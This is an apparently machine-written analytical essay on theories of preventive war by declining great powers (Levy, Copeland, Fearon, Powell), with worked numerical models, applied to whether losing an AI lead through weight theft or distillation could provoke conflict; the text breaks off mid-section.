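# Preventive War by Declining Leaders, and Whether a Leaking AI Lead Fits the Pattern

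## The question: who starts a war when power shifts?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders prefer fighting now to fighting or conceding later from a weaker position. Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that historians have found this reasoning behind many decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. Several theories of great-power conflict depend on it. The political scientist Dale Copeland made it central to his theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which argues that wars that threaten a whole system of states usually begin with the strongest military power in it, once that power's leaders expect a deep and inevitable decline. The argument may also apply to artificial intelligence, because a country whose companies build the best AI systems can quickly lose much of its advantage to theft.

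When one great power gains on another, the rising state has good reason to wait, because each year of peace improves its odds in a war or the terms it can get without one. The stronger state has reason to act early, since its odds are best today. Schweller writes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that, by the strict logic of power politics, a dominant state in decline should attack its challenger as a matter of prudence. Yet shifts of power have only sometimes led to war. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them, and during the Cold War it attacked neither the Soviet nor the Chinese nuclear programme. Schweller explains the variation by type of government and claims that no democracy has ever begun a preventive war. Levy thinks that claim is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained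 than other states.

There is also an obvious case against attacking, which is that a preventive war makes certain a war that the attacker only fears. Bismarck compared it to "suicide for fear of death". And since war harms both sides, two governments that see the shift coming ought to prefer a bargain. But a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. It may promise restraint today and demand more in ten years, when nobody can hold it to the promise. Theorists call this the commitment problem, and it can prevent a bargain that both sides would otherwise accept.

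### Preventive war, preemptive attack and major war

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as an example. A preemptor may not want a war and may only hope to gain the advantage of striking first. A state that fights preventively wants the war, or at least prefers it to the later war or concessions it expects. Japan had a preventive motive when it decided to fight Russia in 1904. Russia was finishing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, which would have made it a harder opponent within a few years.

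States can also use force against a rival's rise without going to war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring a nuclear weapon. "Preventive attack" is the wider term for any forcible act with that purpose, including sabotage and cyberattacks as well as air strikes. Levy draws the line differently, listing covert action among the alternatives to preventive war. The wider term matters for AI because a government might sabotage a rival's data centre when it would never consider invading.

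A major war is an all-out war among a system's great powers in which at least one could be destroyed as a great power. The Second World War is the clearest example. Other writers prefer "general", "global", "systemic" or "hegemonic" war, and Levy's *Theories of General War* treats these as names for the same basic phenomenon. The definition depends on a war's scale, not its motive. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 had a preventive motive but involved only two powers, so it was not a major war. Preventive strikes on reactors are likewise weak evidence about when states start major wars.

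It can be hard to decide who started a war. According to Levy, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the growth of Russian power, but insisted that Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Sparta, the leading power of Greece in the fifth century BC, delivered an ultimatum that left Athens to declare war. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, observes that historians still disagree about which city began it. Copeland's argument is about the state that brings on the war, which need not be the state that fires first.

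Wars also rarely have a single motive. Levy can think of no war for which fear of decline was a sufficient cause by itself, and he prefers to treat prevention as a motive that is present to a greater or lesser degree, rather than to class some wars as preventive.

Finally, decline in this literature means relative decline. The strongest state in a system is a declining leader if it expects to lose ground to a rival, even if it is still growing. If a leader's strength grows from 100 to 120 while its rival's grows from 50 to 110, the leader is stronger than before, but its advantage has shrunk from 100% to about 9%. Levy writes in his early article that a state with rising capabilities can still have a motive for preventive action if its adversary rises faster. He adds that decision makers' perceptions are what count. Sparta may be an example of the role of perception, since some historians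 think Athenian power had already peaked when the Spartans decided that time was against them.

### Equality, preponderance and the attacker

Copeland built his theory from older realist theories, which explain war chiefly by the distribution of power among states. Those theories differ on whether an equal distribution makes war less likely.

Classical realists, of whom Hans Morgenthau is the best known, hold that a balance of power helps keep the peace. When the great powers are roughly equal, a would-be aggressor expects heavy losses and a poor chance of success. When one is much stronger than the rest, it can expect to gain from war, and it attacks out of greed, ambition or what Morgenthau called the lust for power. Classical realists therefore expect a system of several great powers to be safer than a system of two, because weaker states can combine against a strong one. Like them, Copeland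 looks closely at the size of the gaps between states, but he objects that they consider the balance of power at a single moment and not how it is changing. War broke out in 1914 between tight alliances of about equal strength, and Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when the two sides were essentially equal. Morgenthau noticed that fear of decline had caused wars, but he never worked out when it does. A 2001 review of Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* for the American Political Science Association describes the book as an extension of classical realism and judges its diagnosis substantially correct.

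Neorealists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the school, set out the argument late in the Cold War in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. States can end up fighting even if none of them lusts for power. Each arms for its own safety, its neighbours see the arms as a threat, and their response confirms its fears. A state with too little power invites attack, and one with too much provokes others to combine against it, so a sensible government wants an appropriate amount. Waltz thought two great powers safer than several, because each knows where the danger lies and responds promptly. They may overreact and waste money on arms, or fight limited wars. Several powers typically err by miscalculating, which he considered worse because it lets events run on until the great powers are at war. Waltz deliberately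 says little about who attacks and when. He claims to explain why war keeps recurring, and he leaves particular wars to the study of particular situations and people.

Copeland thinks this limit is unnecessary. The number of great powers stays the same for decades while peace turns into war, so that number alone cannot explain why war breaks out. The trend in their relative strength does change, and it is also a property of the whole system. He also doubts that a two-power world is so safe, because a declining state there doesn't need as large a military advantage before it attacks.

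The remaining school, which includes hegemonic stability theory and the closely related power transition theory of A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, reverses the classical view. It holds that a single dominant state keeps the peace because the existing order serves its interests. The danger comes when a challenger nears equality and fights for the status and rewards that the order has denied it. Copeland welcomes the attention to change over time but thinks these theorists have picked the wrong attacker, because a state that is still rising could gain the same security or prestige more easily by waiting. He also cites Organski and Kugler's own measurements, which show that Germany had clearly passed Britain by 1913 and held a significant advantage over it in 1939. On both occasions, then, Germany was a preponderant state rather than a challenger approaching parity. Defenders of the theory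 replied by comparing alliances, which were more evenly matched than single states. This preserves the link between equality and war, but they must accept that the strongest individual state attacked.

Copeland's summary is less fair to Robert Gilpin, whom he groups with Organski. Gilpin wrote in 1988 that his theory does not necessarily address whether the rising or the declining state is responsible for a war, and he admitted that it cannot easily predict who will move first. He also describes Sparta's war as preventive, saying that the Spartans had accepted that they would fight and were deciding only when. His disagreement with Copeland is therefore narrow. Both think that uneven growth is dangerous, but Copeland also claims to know which side will act on it.

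### How a lead in AI can leak

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network makes predictions, such as the next word of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Large clusters of specialised chips repeat this over vast quantities of text, code and other data. The final numbers are called the model weights. Producing them takes scarce chips, a great deal of money and skilled staff, but anyone with access to the files can copy them.

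Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model without training it. They still need chips, and many of them to serve millions of users or run thousands of automated tasks at once. But they have all of the model's abilities from the first day, and can train the copy further, for instance to remove restrictions the developer built in. The weights do not include the data, methods or people that produced them, so someone who takes only the weights gets one generation of the technology and only indirect help with the next.

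Distillation copies part of a model's ability without access to its weights. The taker sends many questions or tasks to the model through the same service that paying customers use, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors doing it without permission. How much ability transfers depends on which questions the taker asks and how good its own model was to begin with. The taker must also already have the chips and engineers to do the training. Better security for the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the taker uses answers that the service gives its customers.

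Either method can make a leader decline while its own models keep improving. The usual measure of an AI lead is how many months one country's best models appear before equally capable models elsewhere. If a leader finishes a new model every January and a rival needs a year to match each one, the lead is twelve months. If the rival copies the newest weights in March, its lag on that model falls to two months, and both countries have the same best model until the following January. The leader keeps its model and finishes the next one on schedule, but it loses ten months as the only country with the current one. If distillation instead let the rival come close to each new model after six months, the leader would keep some advantage all year, but a smaller one than it would have had without distillation.

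### Depth, certainty and permanence

"Decline" covers several things in that example, and they can vary independently.

Depth is how far the leader expects to fall relative to the rival if it takes no strong action. Losing ten months of exclusive use is a smaller fall than dropping permanently behind a rival that can then dictate terms. Levy expects the motive for war to grow with the size of the shift. He expects complete reversals of rank to be more dangerous than partial shifts, except when a partial shift carries the rival across a military threshold, especially the nuclear one. Whether any level of AI ability amounts to such a threshold is an open question.

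Certainty is the probability that the leader assigns to the decline happening at all. Copeland writes of "inevitable" decline, which is a demanding standard. Even when a theft has already happened, its consequences for the balance of power may be very hard to predict.

Permanence is how long the leader expects its loss of power to last. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's military gains to be temporary, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical reason they chose appeasement. The loss from a single theft of weights looks similarly temporary, since the leader's next model restores most of the gap. The loss would be closer to permanent if a rival could repeat the theft with every generation, or if it stole the training methods.

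Levy suggests that when power shifts quickly, leaders take the speed as a sign of how far the shift will go, and have less time to find allies, rearm or reach an agreement. Copying a file is about as fast as a shift in capability can be, so a government might mistake a sudden but small loss for the start of a large one.

All of this assumes that AI capability matters to national power, which is disputed. Proponents argue that capable models can speed up weapons research, cyber operations and economic growth, and so add to a state's potential power, meaning the population, resources and technical base from which it can later build economic and military strength. Sceptics answer that the benefits depend on how well armies and firms use a technology, and that this ability can take decades to develop and can't be stolen. Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. Waltz argued that once a state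 can retaliate after any attack, additional enemy forces don't increase the threat to it, and that the probability of major war among nuclear states approaches zero. If he was right, a nuclear-armed leader could fall well behind in AI and still be safe from conquest, unless AI gave its rival a way to disarm it first.

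## Copeland's theory of the declining leader

Copeland's theory is about how a government responds when it expects to lose its lead. He assumes that the government is rational, seeks security, and can't be sure what its rivals will want in the future. Greed, ideology and the personalities of rulers play no part in the basic argument. It depends instead on what he calls the "dynamic differential", which combines the present gap in military strength between the great powers with how leaders expect that gap to change.

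In the Chinese-language review *Another Realist Interpretation of the Origins of Major War*, Wei Zongyou (2002) explains that Copeland modelled his theory on microeconomics. Without studying each firm's managers, an economist can predict that firms will raise prices when their costs rise. Copeland similarly holds domestic conditions constant and predicts how a state's behaviour changes as the balance of power changes. He hopes to explain when a government turns to war and when it gives way, a question Waltz had left to the study of particular countries.

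Schweller's argument about democracies challenges this method because it implies that two states facing the same decline will act differently if one of them holds elections. A government that has to persuade a legislature may be unable to choose war. A ruler who fears a coup may care more about the next year in office than about the state's safety over several decades. Copeland replies with thirteen cases from ten periods between ancient Greece and the 1960s, arguing that declining powers behaved alike although their governments differed widely. Wei admires the archival work but suspects that some readers won't accept Copeland's account of the two world wars, which attributes both mainly to German fear of Russian growth. If those readers are right, Copeland loses the support of his two most important cases.

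### The options and how a leader ranks them

In his second chapter, Copeland gives the declining state one objective, which is to choose the policy with the highest "expected probability of survival" over the foreseeable future. Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of notes by anonymous graduate students that quotes the chapter, lists five policies open to the leader. From softest to hardest, it can reassure the rising state or make concessions to it, do nothing, try to deter and contain it (for example by enlarging its own forces or recruiting allies), start a crisis, or start a war. A crisis here means a deliberate confrontation that forces the rival to back down or risk a war.

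The leader's danger depends on the present gap in military strength, how far the leader will fall if it takes no strong action, and how likely that fall is. When Copeland calls a decline inevitable, he must mean that mild measures won't stop it, because if nothing could, a war would be pointless too.

According to Wikisum, Copeland says the leader must also consider whether a hard line could overcome the decline, how much it would raise the risk of an unintended major war, and how likely the rising state is to attack later if allowed to keep rising. War can start unintentionally because both sides put forces on alert in a crisis, and each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to strike. A leader that wanted only to frighten its rival into a concession can therefore end up fighting.

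Copeland's main prediction is that leaders accept a greater risk of escalation to war as the decline they expect gets worse. A rational leader still avoids war when something less dangerous would do. Such a leader prefers an arms programme that restores the balance in five years to a crisis, and a crisis that wins a lasting concession to a war. Levy had earlier linked the preventive motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall and how likely a later war is. Copeland's theory also covers how leaders choose among measures short of war and the risk that those measures escalate, so he can apply it to the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba as well as to wars.

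### A worked case

Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose a leader would survive a war fought today with probability 0.70. If it waits, it perishes only if the decline happens, the rival then attacks, and the leader fails to survive the attack. Let q be the probability of decline, a the chance that the rival attacks after it, and s the leader's chance of surviving that late attack. Then:

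survival from waiting = 1 − q·a·(1 − s)

With a = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the leader's chance of surviving if it waits is 1 − 0.4q, which is below 0.70 only when q, the probability of decline, exceeds 0.75. If the leader puts q at 0.6, its chance of surviving is 0.76, so it stays at peace. If it puts q at 0.9, its chance is 0.64, and war is the better choice.

The depth of the decline enters through s. The further the leader falls, the worse its chance of surviving a late attack. With a still at 0.5, the results are:

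| Survival if attacked late (s) | Survival from waiting if decline is certain | Leader chooses war if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | never |

A leader that expects a deeper decline needs less certainty that it will happen before it attacks. But if the decline would be shallow, even a leader that is sure of it has no reason to attack. For example, a leader that would still have a 40% chance of surviving a late attack gains nothing by fighting now. This is why Copeland says the risk of war rises when decline looks both deep and inevitable.

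The leader's 0.70 chance of surviving a war today reflects the present military gap. If that chance were only 0.50, then with a = 0.5 and s = 0.2 waiting would always be better, because even a certain decline would leave the leader with a 0.60 chance of survival. A state facing a severe decline may therefore keep the peace because it is already too weak to gain from fighting. This is the main reason Copeland expects the attacker to be a dominant state.

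The permanence of decline affects a, although Copeland doesn't list it as a separate variable. If a weakened leader runs a 7% risk of attack each year, the risk is about 0.5 over ten years but about 0.14 over two. In the two-year case, the leader's chance of surviving if it waits is 0.89, even when decline is certain. A leader that expects its weakness to be brief therefore has much less reason for war than one that expects it to last.

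If the leader can also start a crisis, war may no longer be the best choice. Take the leader who puts decline at 90%, for whom waiting gives a 0.64 chance of survival and war gives 0.70. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of sliding into war, with the same 0.70 chance of survival. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that the rival makes a concession that ends the danger, and otherwise the leader goes back to waiting. The leader's overall chance of survival is then about 0.80, better than war or waiting. If there were no chance of a concession, the figure would be 0.65 and the leader would attack instead. The crisis and war are equally good when that chance is one in six. So even a deep and probable decline should lead straight to war only if the leader thinks milder options are very unlikely to work.

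Copeland's criterion counts only survival, so it probably makes war look more attractive than it is to leaders who care about more than the state's existence. By this criterion, a leader with a 0.70 chance of surviving a war and a 0.69 chance of surviving peace should fight, even if the war might kill millions of its citizens and ruin its economy. Most governments would want a larger margin. If leaders consider the losses in a war they survive to be as bad as a further 10-point cut in their chance of survival, war is worth only 0.60 to them. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.2, they then never prefer war, however certain the decline.

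### What the rising state will want

The rival's intentions enter the calculation through a, the chance of a later attack. Copeland assumes that leaders remain uncertain about it, and he argues that this uncertainty is enough to make decline dangerous. A friendly government can fall, or its ambitions can grow with its strength. Wei describes how Copeland applied the theory to China in 2000. The United States was then ahead in every kind of power, and Copeland recommended continued engagement. But he expected that if China kept growing for another ten or twenty years, an American decision to contain it would depend less on Chinese goodwill than on the risks of a hard line and on how deep and irreversible American leaders thought their own decline was.

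Copeland's theory may give too little weight to what a government can learn about its rival. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a dissertation from the University of Virginia, argues that a declining state can test a rising state's intentions, for example by withdrawing from a region. A hostile state is more likely to try to overturn the order there once nobody restrains it, while a benign state leaves the order alone. The declining state can then contain a hostile riser and avoid an unnecessary conflict with a benign one. The dissertation's examples include Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere, which it connects with improved relations between Britain and the United States.

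Knowing whether the rival is hostile could help the leader a lot. Suppose decline is certain, s is 0.2, and the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to be hostile, with a 90% chance of attacking later, or benign, with a 10% chance. The average value of a is then 0.5, so waiting gives the leader a 0.60 chance of survival. Attacking now gives it 0.70, so it attacks. If it could find out the rival's type first, it would fight a hostile rival with a 0.70 chance of survival and leave a benign one alone with a 0.92 chance, for an average of 0.81. Finding out takes time, and the leader's military position worsens meanwhile, but the delay is still worthwhile if the leader would have a better than 0.48 chance of surviving the postponed war.

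Copeland's point that a rising state does better to wait is a good reply to the dissertation. A patient hostile state has reason to behave as a benign one would, so its restraint in a region the leader has just left shows only that it doesn't want a fight yet. The dissertation's method works best on rising states that are impatient or expect the opportunity to disappear, and leaders can't use it to learn what a later government will want. I don't think Copeland's theory ignores intentions, but it depends on leaders being unable to learn much about them before it is too late to act.

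### Why some declines look final

Copeland distinguishes three kinds of power: military power; economic power, which is a country's total economic activity; and potential power, the base on which it can build the other two. He separates them because a state can lead in military power while lagging in the economic and potential power that produce it. He predicts that a declining state takes greater risks the further it lags in these two.

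If a leader has an economy of 100 and spends 20% of it on its armed forces, while a rival has an economy of 200 and spends 5%, the leader spends 20 to the rival's 10 and is twice as strong. If the rival raises its share to 15%, it spends 30, and the leader has to spend 30% of its economy to keep up. At 25% the rival spends 50, and the leader has to spend half its economy to match it. The leader was ahead only because the rival had not yet made the effort. If the leader instead has the economy of 200 and the rival has 100, the leader can match any increase by raising its own share half as much, so it has no reason to think its lead is doomed.

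Wei describes three forms of decline that Copeland distinguishes on this basis. In the first, the leader's economic, technological and social base stagnates relative to those of other states. In the second, the leader is strong militarily but inferior in economic and potential power, as in the example of the leader with the smaller economy. Copeland considers both deep and irreversible, and he expects them to produce preventive wars. The third, which he calls "power oscillations", is a loss of military or geopolitical position caused by a rival's short-term success in an arms race or in winning allies.

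A leader in an oscillation has the resources to recover but may be vulnerable until it does. Copeland expects it to take a hard line or even start a crisis, but generally not to start a war. This narrows the theory a great deal, because many of the setbacks that alarm governments are oscillations. Oscillations are still dangerous, because a crisis started over a temporary weakness can slide into war.

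Leaders need to know which kind of decline they are in to apply the distinction, but they may not be able to tell. *The Weary Titan*, a history of Britain's relative decline between 1895 and 1905, begins by observing that scholars have rarely studied, and poorly understand, how governments measure relative power or notice that it is changing. Forecasts are often wrong. In the late 1980s, many American commentators expected Japan to overtake the United States economically, but Japan then stagnated for a decade. If leaders can't reliably foresee decline, an honest adviser may never be able to give them a probability like the 75% in the worked case.

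Copeland could reply that his theory concerns what leaders believe, and that a mistaken forecast can influence them as much as a correct one. He would then need evidence of their beliefs at the time. If a historian infers from the outbreak of war that the leaders must have thought decline inevitable, no case can count against the theory. Potential power offers a partial check on such inferences, because population and territory are easy to measure and slow to change. A leading state with half its rival's population has observable grounds for pessimism, whatever its officials privately forecast. Technology and education are harder to measure and can change quickly, so the check is weakest where decline comes from a rival's technical progress.

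### One rival or several

Copeland expects a declining state in a multipolar system, one with several great powers, to start a major war only if it is markedly stronger than each of the others individually. In a bipolar system, which has only two great powers, the declining state may attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker one. Copeland presented an early version of the theory in *Neorealism and the Myth of Bipolar Stability*, a 1996 article in the journal *Security Studies* that challenged the belief that bipolar systems are safer.

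Attacking a rising rival is riskier for a declining power when there are other great powers, because even a victory can leave it weaker than the states that stayed out of the war. Suppose there are five great powers, each with a strength of 100, and one that expects to decline attacks the rival that is gaining on it. Even if it wins, it may lose half its strength, leaving it with 50 against three powers that still have 100 each. If there were only two great powers to begin with, the same victory with the same losses would leave the winner with 50 and no equal.

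The other three may also refuse to stand aside. If they think they are next, they will join the victim, and the attacker will face a combined strength of 400. Only a leader far stronger than any single rival can hope to defeat such a coalition, or to defeat some of its members before the rest are ready. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany before 1914, for example, was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined.

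Instead of going to war, a declining state in a multipolar system can also seek allies among states that fear the same rival. Their support may deter an attack after its own strength has faded. A declining leader in a bipolar system has no partner large enough to do this, so it has fewer ways to avoid war, and it also needs less superiority to fight one. According to Wei, Copeland concluded that neorealists were wrong to fear the return of a multipolar world after the Cold War, because he thought major war was much less likely in one. For him, the important question was whether the balance between the great powers was about to change substantially.

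Copeland argues that the attacker is generally a dominant state in decline, but he allows that in a bipolar system the weaker great power may also attack if it expects to fall further. This makes the theory less precise. Almost any war between two great powers will involve one that expects to lose ground, so which state attacked is a weaker test of the theory there than in a multipolar system. Better evidence in bipolar cases would be whether the attacker moved when its expectations got worse.

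### From decline to war

A declining leader can arrive at war without having wanted it. Wikisum lists five paths in Copeland's account:

1. The leader prefers war to peace and attacks, with or without a crisis beforehand.
2. The leader has already decided on war and provokes a crisis to justify it.
3. The leader provokes a crisis to change the existing situation. It would accept a peaceful change, but it prefers fighting to leaving things as they are, so it goes to war when the rival won't concede.
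4. The leader prefers peace, but it comes to believe that the other side is about to attack and strikes first.
5. The leader provokes a crisis although it would rather live with the existing situation than fight. Once it has committed itself, it fights because backing down would make it look weak in the future.

Copeland's most important case is Germany in 1914, where he thinks leaders deliberately provoked a crisis to bring on war with Russia. Other historians think the crisis got out of control. Both accounts can fit everything Germany did in public, and they differ only over whether its leaders would have welcomed a peaceful way out, so a researcher needs private records to distinguish between them.

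Wei also attributes to Copeland's first chapter the stronger claim that every major war between rational, security-seeking states must be preventive. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes a preemptive attack by a leader that prefers peace. Fear of decline may explain why that leader provoked a dangerous crisis earlier, but it doesn't explain the decision to fight. The claim is defensible for wars chosen in advance. For other wars, the theory explains why a government risked war, and accident or misjudgement explains why war followed.

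### Trade and the expectation of decline

Copeland's later work gives more attention to why leaders expect to decline. In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), he argues that great powers compete mainly over trade and investment. In his model, as Nathaniel Smith's review for the Independent Institute explains it, a great power trades with its allies, with neutral states, and with the core partners of its main rival. Its foreign policy depends above all on whether it expects to keep access to the neutral states and the rival's partners. If it expects the rival to shut it out of markets and raw materials, it expects its economy to fall behind, and eventually its armed forces.

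In this version, the decline is partly caused by another government's policy, which that government can change. Copeland advises against worsening the prospects of a rival already in economic decline, citing Japan in 1941 as an example of the violent response that can follow. He also suggests that Khrushchev might have worried less about a short spell of Soviet inferiority before the Cuban missile crisis if he had been more confident that the Americans were not trying to ruin the Soviet economy. Such a power oscillation may look more dangerous to a leader who is also pessimistic about the long term.

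The later theory also considers the rival's intentions directly. Leaders ask whether their rival is rational and mainly wants security, and they try to predict how its character will change. When they think it is becoming less rational or more interested in glory, they expect worse access to trade and adopt harder policies. The rival responds in kind, and mistrust grows on both sides. Copeland still ranks ideology and domestic pressures below security. Responsible Statecraft's review quotes his description of American leaders as "careful calculators of national security through the lens of commercial power".

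These additions answer part of the complaint about intentions, but they make the theory harder to test, because a researcher now has to establish what leaders believed about future trade and the rival's character as well as about military power. If a promise of continued trade can remove a declining leader's reason to fight, the two governments also have something to negotiate over, which the survival calculation leaves out. Bargaining theorists object to accounts of preventive war like Copeland's on the same grounds.

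## Bargaining models: when decline leads to war and when to a deal

A rising state that is still weak has a lot to lose from a war, and it could offer the leader enough territory, trade or influence to make the leader prefer peace. Copeland's theory doesn't explain why the two would fail to reach such a deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that any theory in which rational governments go to war must explain why they didn't reach a deal that both preferred to fighting. Suppose a leader and its rival dispute territory worth 100. The leader would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. Fighting is then worth 70 to the leader and 10 to the rival. If they agree to split the territory 80–20 instead, each is better off by 10, and any share for the leader between 70 and 90 beats war for both. Such a range exists however strong the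 leader is, so its superiority can't explain an attack. Fearon complained that accounts of preventive war usually gave reasons for fighting now rather than later, but didn't address whether the two states could have struck a bargain that was better than either.

He found two convincing reasons why bargaining fails. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Russian leaders underrated the Japanese military before the war of 1904. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A war with a preventive motive can therefore also be caused by private information.

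The other reason is the commitment problem. Some writers add a third reason, that certain prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answers that two states could award such a prize by a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. They can't rely on a lottery because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, so this is a commitment problem too.

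### Why a rising state's promises fail

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two governments agree about the balance of power, fully understand each other's aims and want to avoid the costs of fighting. They may still fight because of the commitment problem. The leader knows that once its rival is stronger, it will give in to the rival's demands rather than fight a war it would probably lose. It therefore compares a war today with the terms it would have to accept later.

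Fearon's declining state therefore fears the peace that will follow its decline, and it might attack even if it were sure that its rival would never attack it. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining leverage over a country that relied on oil. Copeland's leader, by contrast, is trying to ensure the state's survival. The difference matters for nuclear-armed states, because a state that nobody can conquer may still lose markets, allies and influence in negotiations.

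Before 1914, Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to remove the reason for an attack by promising restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have adopted one, whatever it had originally wanted.

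### The condition for war

Powell modelled shifting power in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). His 2006 article gives a general test that compares what the stronger side can get by fighting now with the most the weaker side can credibly promise it. The version below uses this test with one-off costs of war, as in Fearon's model.

Suppose the disputed prize yields a benefit worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. Governments value a benefit next year at a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same benefit today. The whole stream of benefits from now on is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9. The leader would win a war this year with probability p1, and a war in any later year with the lower probability p2. A war causes a one-time loss of cA for the leader and cB for the rising state.

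1. If the leader fights now, it can expect p1/(1 − δ) − cA.
2. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole of this year's benefit, which is 1.
3. Next year the rising state could fight and expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB. It will never settle for less than that, so the leader can't believe a promise that would leave it with less.
4. The leader can hope for whatever remains of next year's stream, which is p2/(1 − δ) + cB. Seen from today, this is worth δ times as much.
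5. War follows if the amount in step 1 exceeds the best possible deal: p1/(1 − δ) − cA > 1 + δ[p2/(1 − δ) + cB].

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms gives:

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + cA + δcB)

The left side grows as the leader's prospects fall further, and the right side grows with both states' costs of war. The rising state's costs count because a state that would suffer badly in a later war will settle for less, so it can credibly leave more for the leader.

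Suppose δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.8 and both costs are 1, so war costs each side a tenth of the prize's value. The right side is then 0.29. If the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.4, the left side is 0.44 and war follows. If it falls only to 0.7, the left side is 0.17 and a deal is possible. The threshold is about 0.57. If both costs are 5, half the prize's value, the right side is 1.05. The left side can't exceed 1, so no fall is large enough to cause war.

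| Cost of war to each side | Leader's chance falls from 0.8 to | Value of war now | Best credible deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 7 | 8.2 | Deal possible |
| 1 | 0.4 | 7 | 5.5 | War |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 9.1 | Deal possible |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | Deal possible |

"Deal possible" depends on the assumption in step 4 that the rising state, once strong, takes only what it could get by fighting and leaves everything else to the leader. Fearon instead assumes that the rising state makes all the offers and next year will leave the leader just enough to prevent a war. The right side of the inequality then shrinks to (1 − δ)[1 + (1 − δ)cA], or 0.11 when the cost is 1, and the fall to 0.7 leads to war. The leader can expect only 6.4 from waiting, against 7 from fighting. The rising state would gladly promise better terms today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year.

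On Fearon's assumption, a leader may still fight even when war would cost it 5. With a fall to 0.7, fighting is worth 3 to the leader and waiting is worth 2.8. The leader foresees that if it dreads a later war, the rival can make it accept a worse deal. It is certain to hold back only if war would cost it more than 7, because taking this year's benefit and losing everything afterwards would then be better than fighting. A nuclear war would probably cost that much, unless the leader believed it could destroy the rival's weapons first.

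The result also depends on whether the costs of war are one-off or permanent. A one-off cost matters little to a patient government, which weighs it against a long future. If δ rises to 0.99 and the costs stay at 1, the right side of the original inequality drops to 0.03, and even the fall to 0.7 leads to war. Powell prefers to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. Under that assumption, very patient governments would find a war that destroys 20% of the prize worth starting only if the leader's chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half the prize, no fall is large enough to make it worth starting. The truth probably lies between the two assumptions, because cities and industries usually recover from war but a ruined alliance or a poisoned territory may not.

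### Speed and the total size of a shift

Powell attributes war to shifts that are large and rapid. Slowing a shift helps avoid war because the rising state has more years to hand over the whole benefit before it is strong enough to refuse. The next table spreads the same fall, from 0.8 to 0.4, evenly over different numbers of years, with costs of 1. War now is worth 7 to the leader in every case.

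| Years the fall takes | Best credible deal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | War |
| 2 | 5.95 | War |
| 3 | 6.36 | War |
| 4 | 6.72 | War |
| 5 | 7.05 | Deal possible |

Applying the inequality to one year at a time would give the wrong answer for most of these rows. When the fall takes two years, the leader's chance drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and then from 0.6 to 0.4. The left side is 0.26 for the first step and 0.24 for the second, both below 0.29, yet war still follows. A rising state that expects to be much stronger in two years will not accept a deal next year that gives up those later gains, even though a war next year would get it less. Its expected gains from waiting therefore limit what it can promise now. Colin Krainin developed this criticism in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), which argues that slow shifts can lead to war if they go on for long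 enough.

Concessions can also shift power. If two states bargain over a mountain pass or a river line, the state that gives it up is weaker in the next round, and one concession may lead to many. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which this does not cause war as long as small concessions produce small changes in the odds of winning one. The rising state asks for a little more each time, and its opponent never does better by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when a small concession produces a sudden jump in the odds. How big the jump must be again depends on who has the bargaining power. If the dissatisfied state makes all the offers, any jump can be enough, but if its opponent makes them all, only a large one is. This partly supports Levy's view that a partial shift is dangerous when it carries a rival across a military threshold.

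### When the fall is only temporary

The inequality includes the rising state's chance of winning next year but nothing about later years, so a leader that expects to be weak for one year faces the same calculation as one that expects to be weak permanently.

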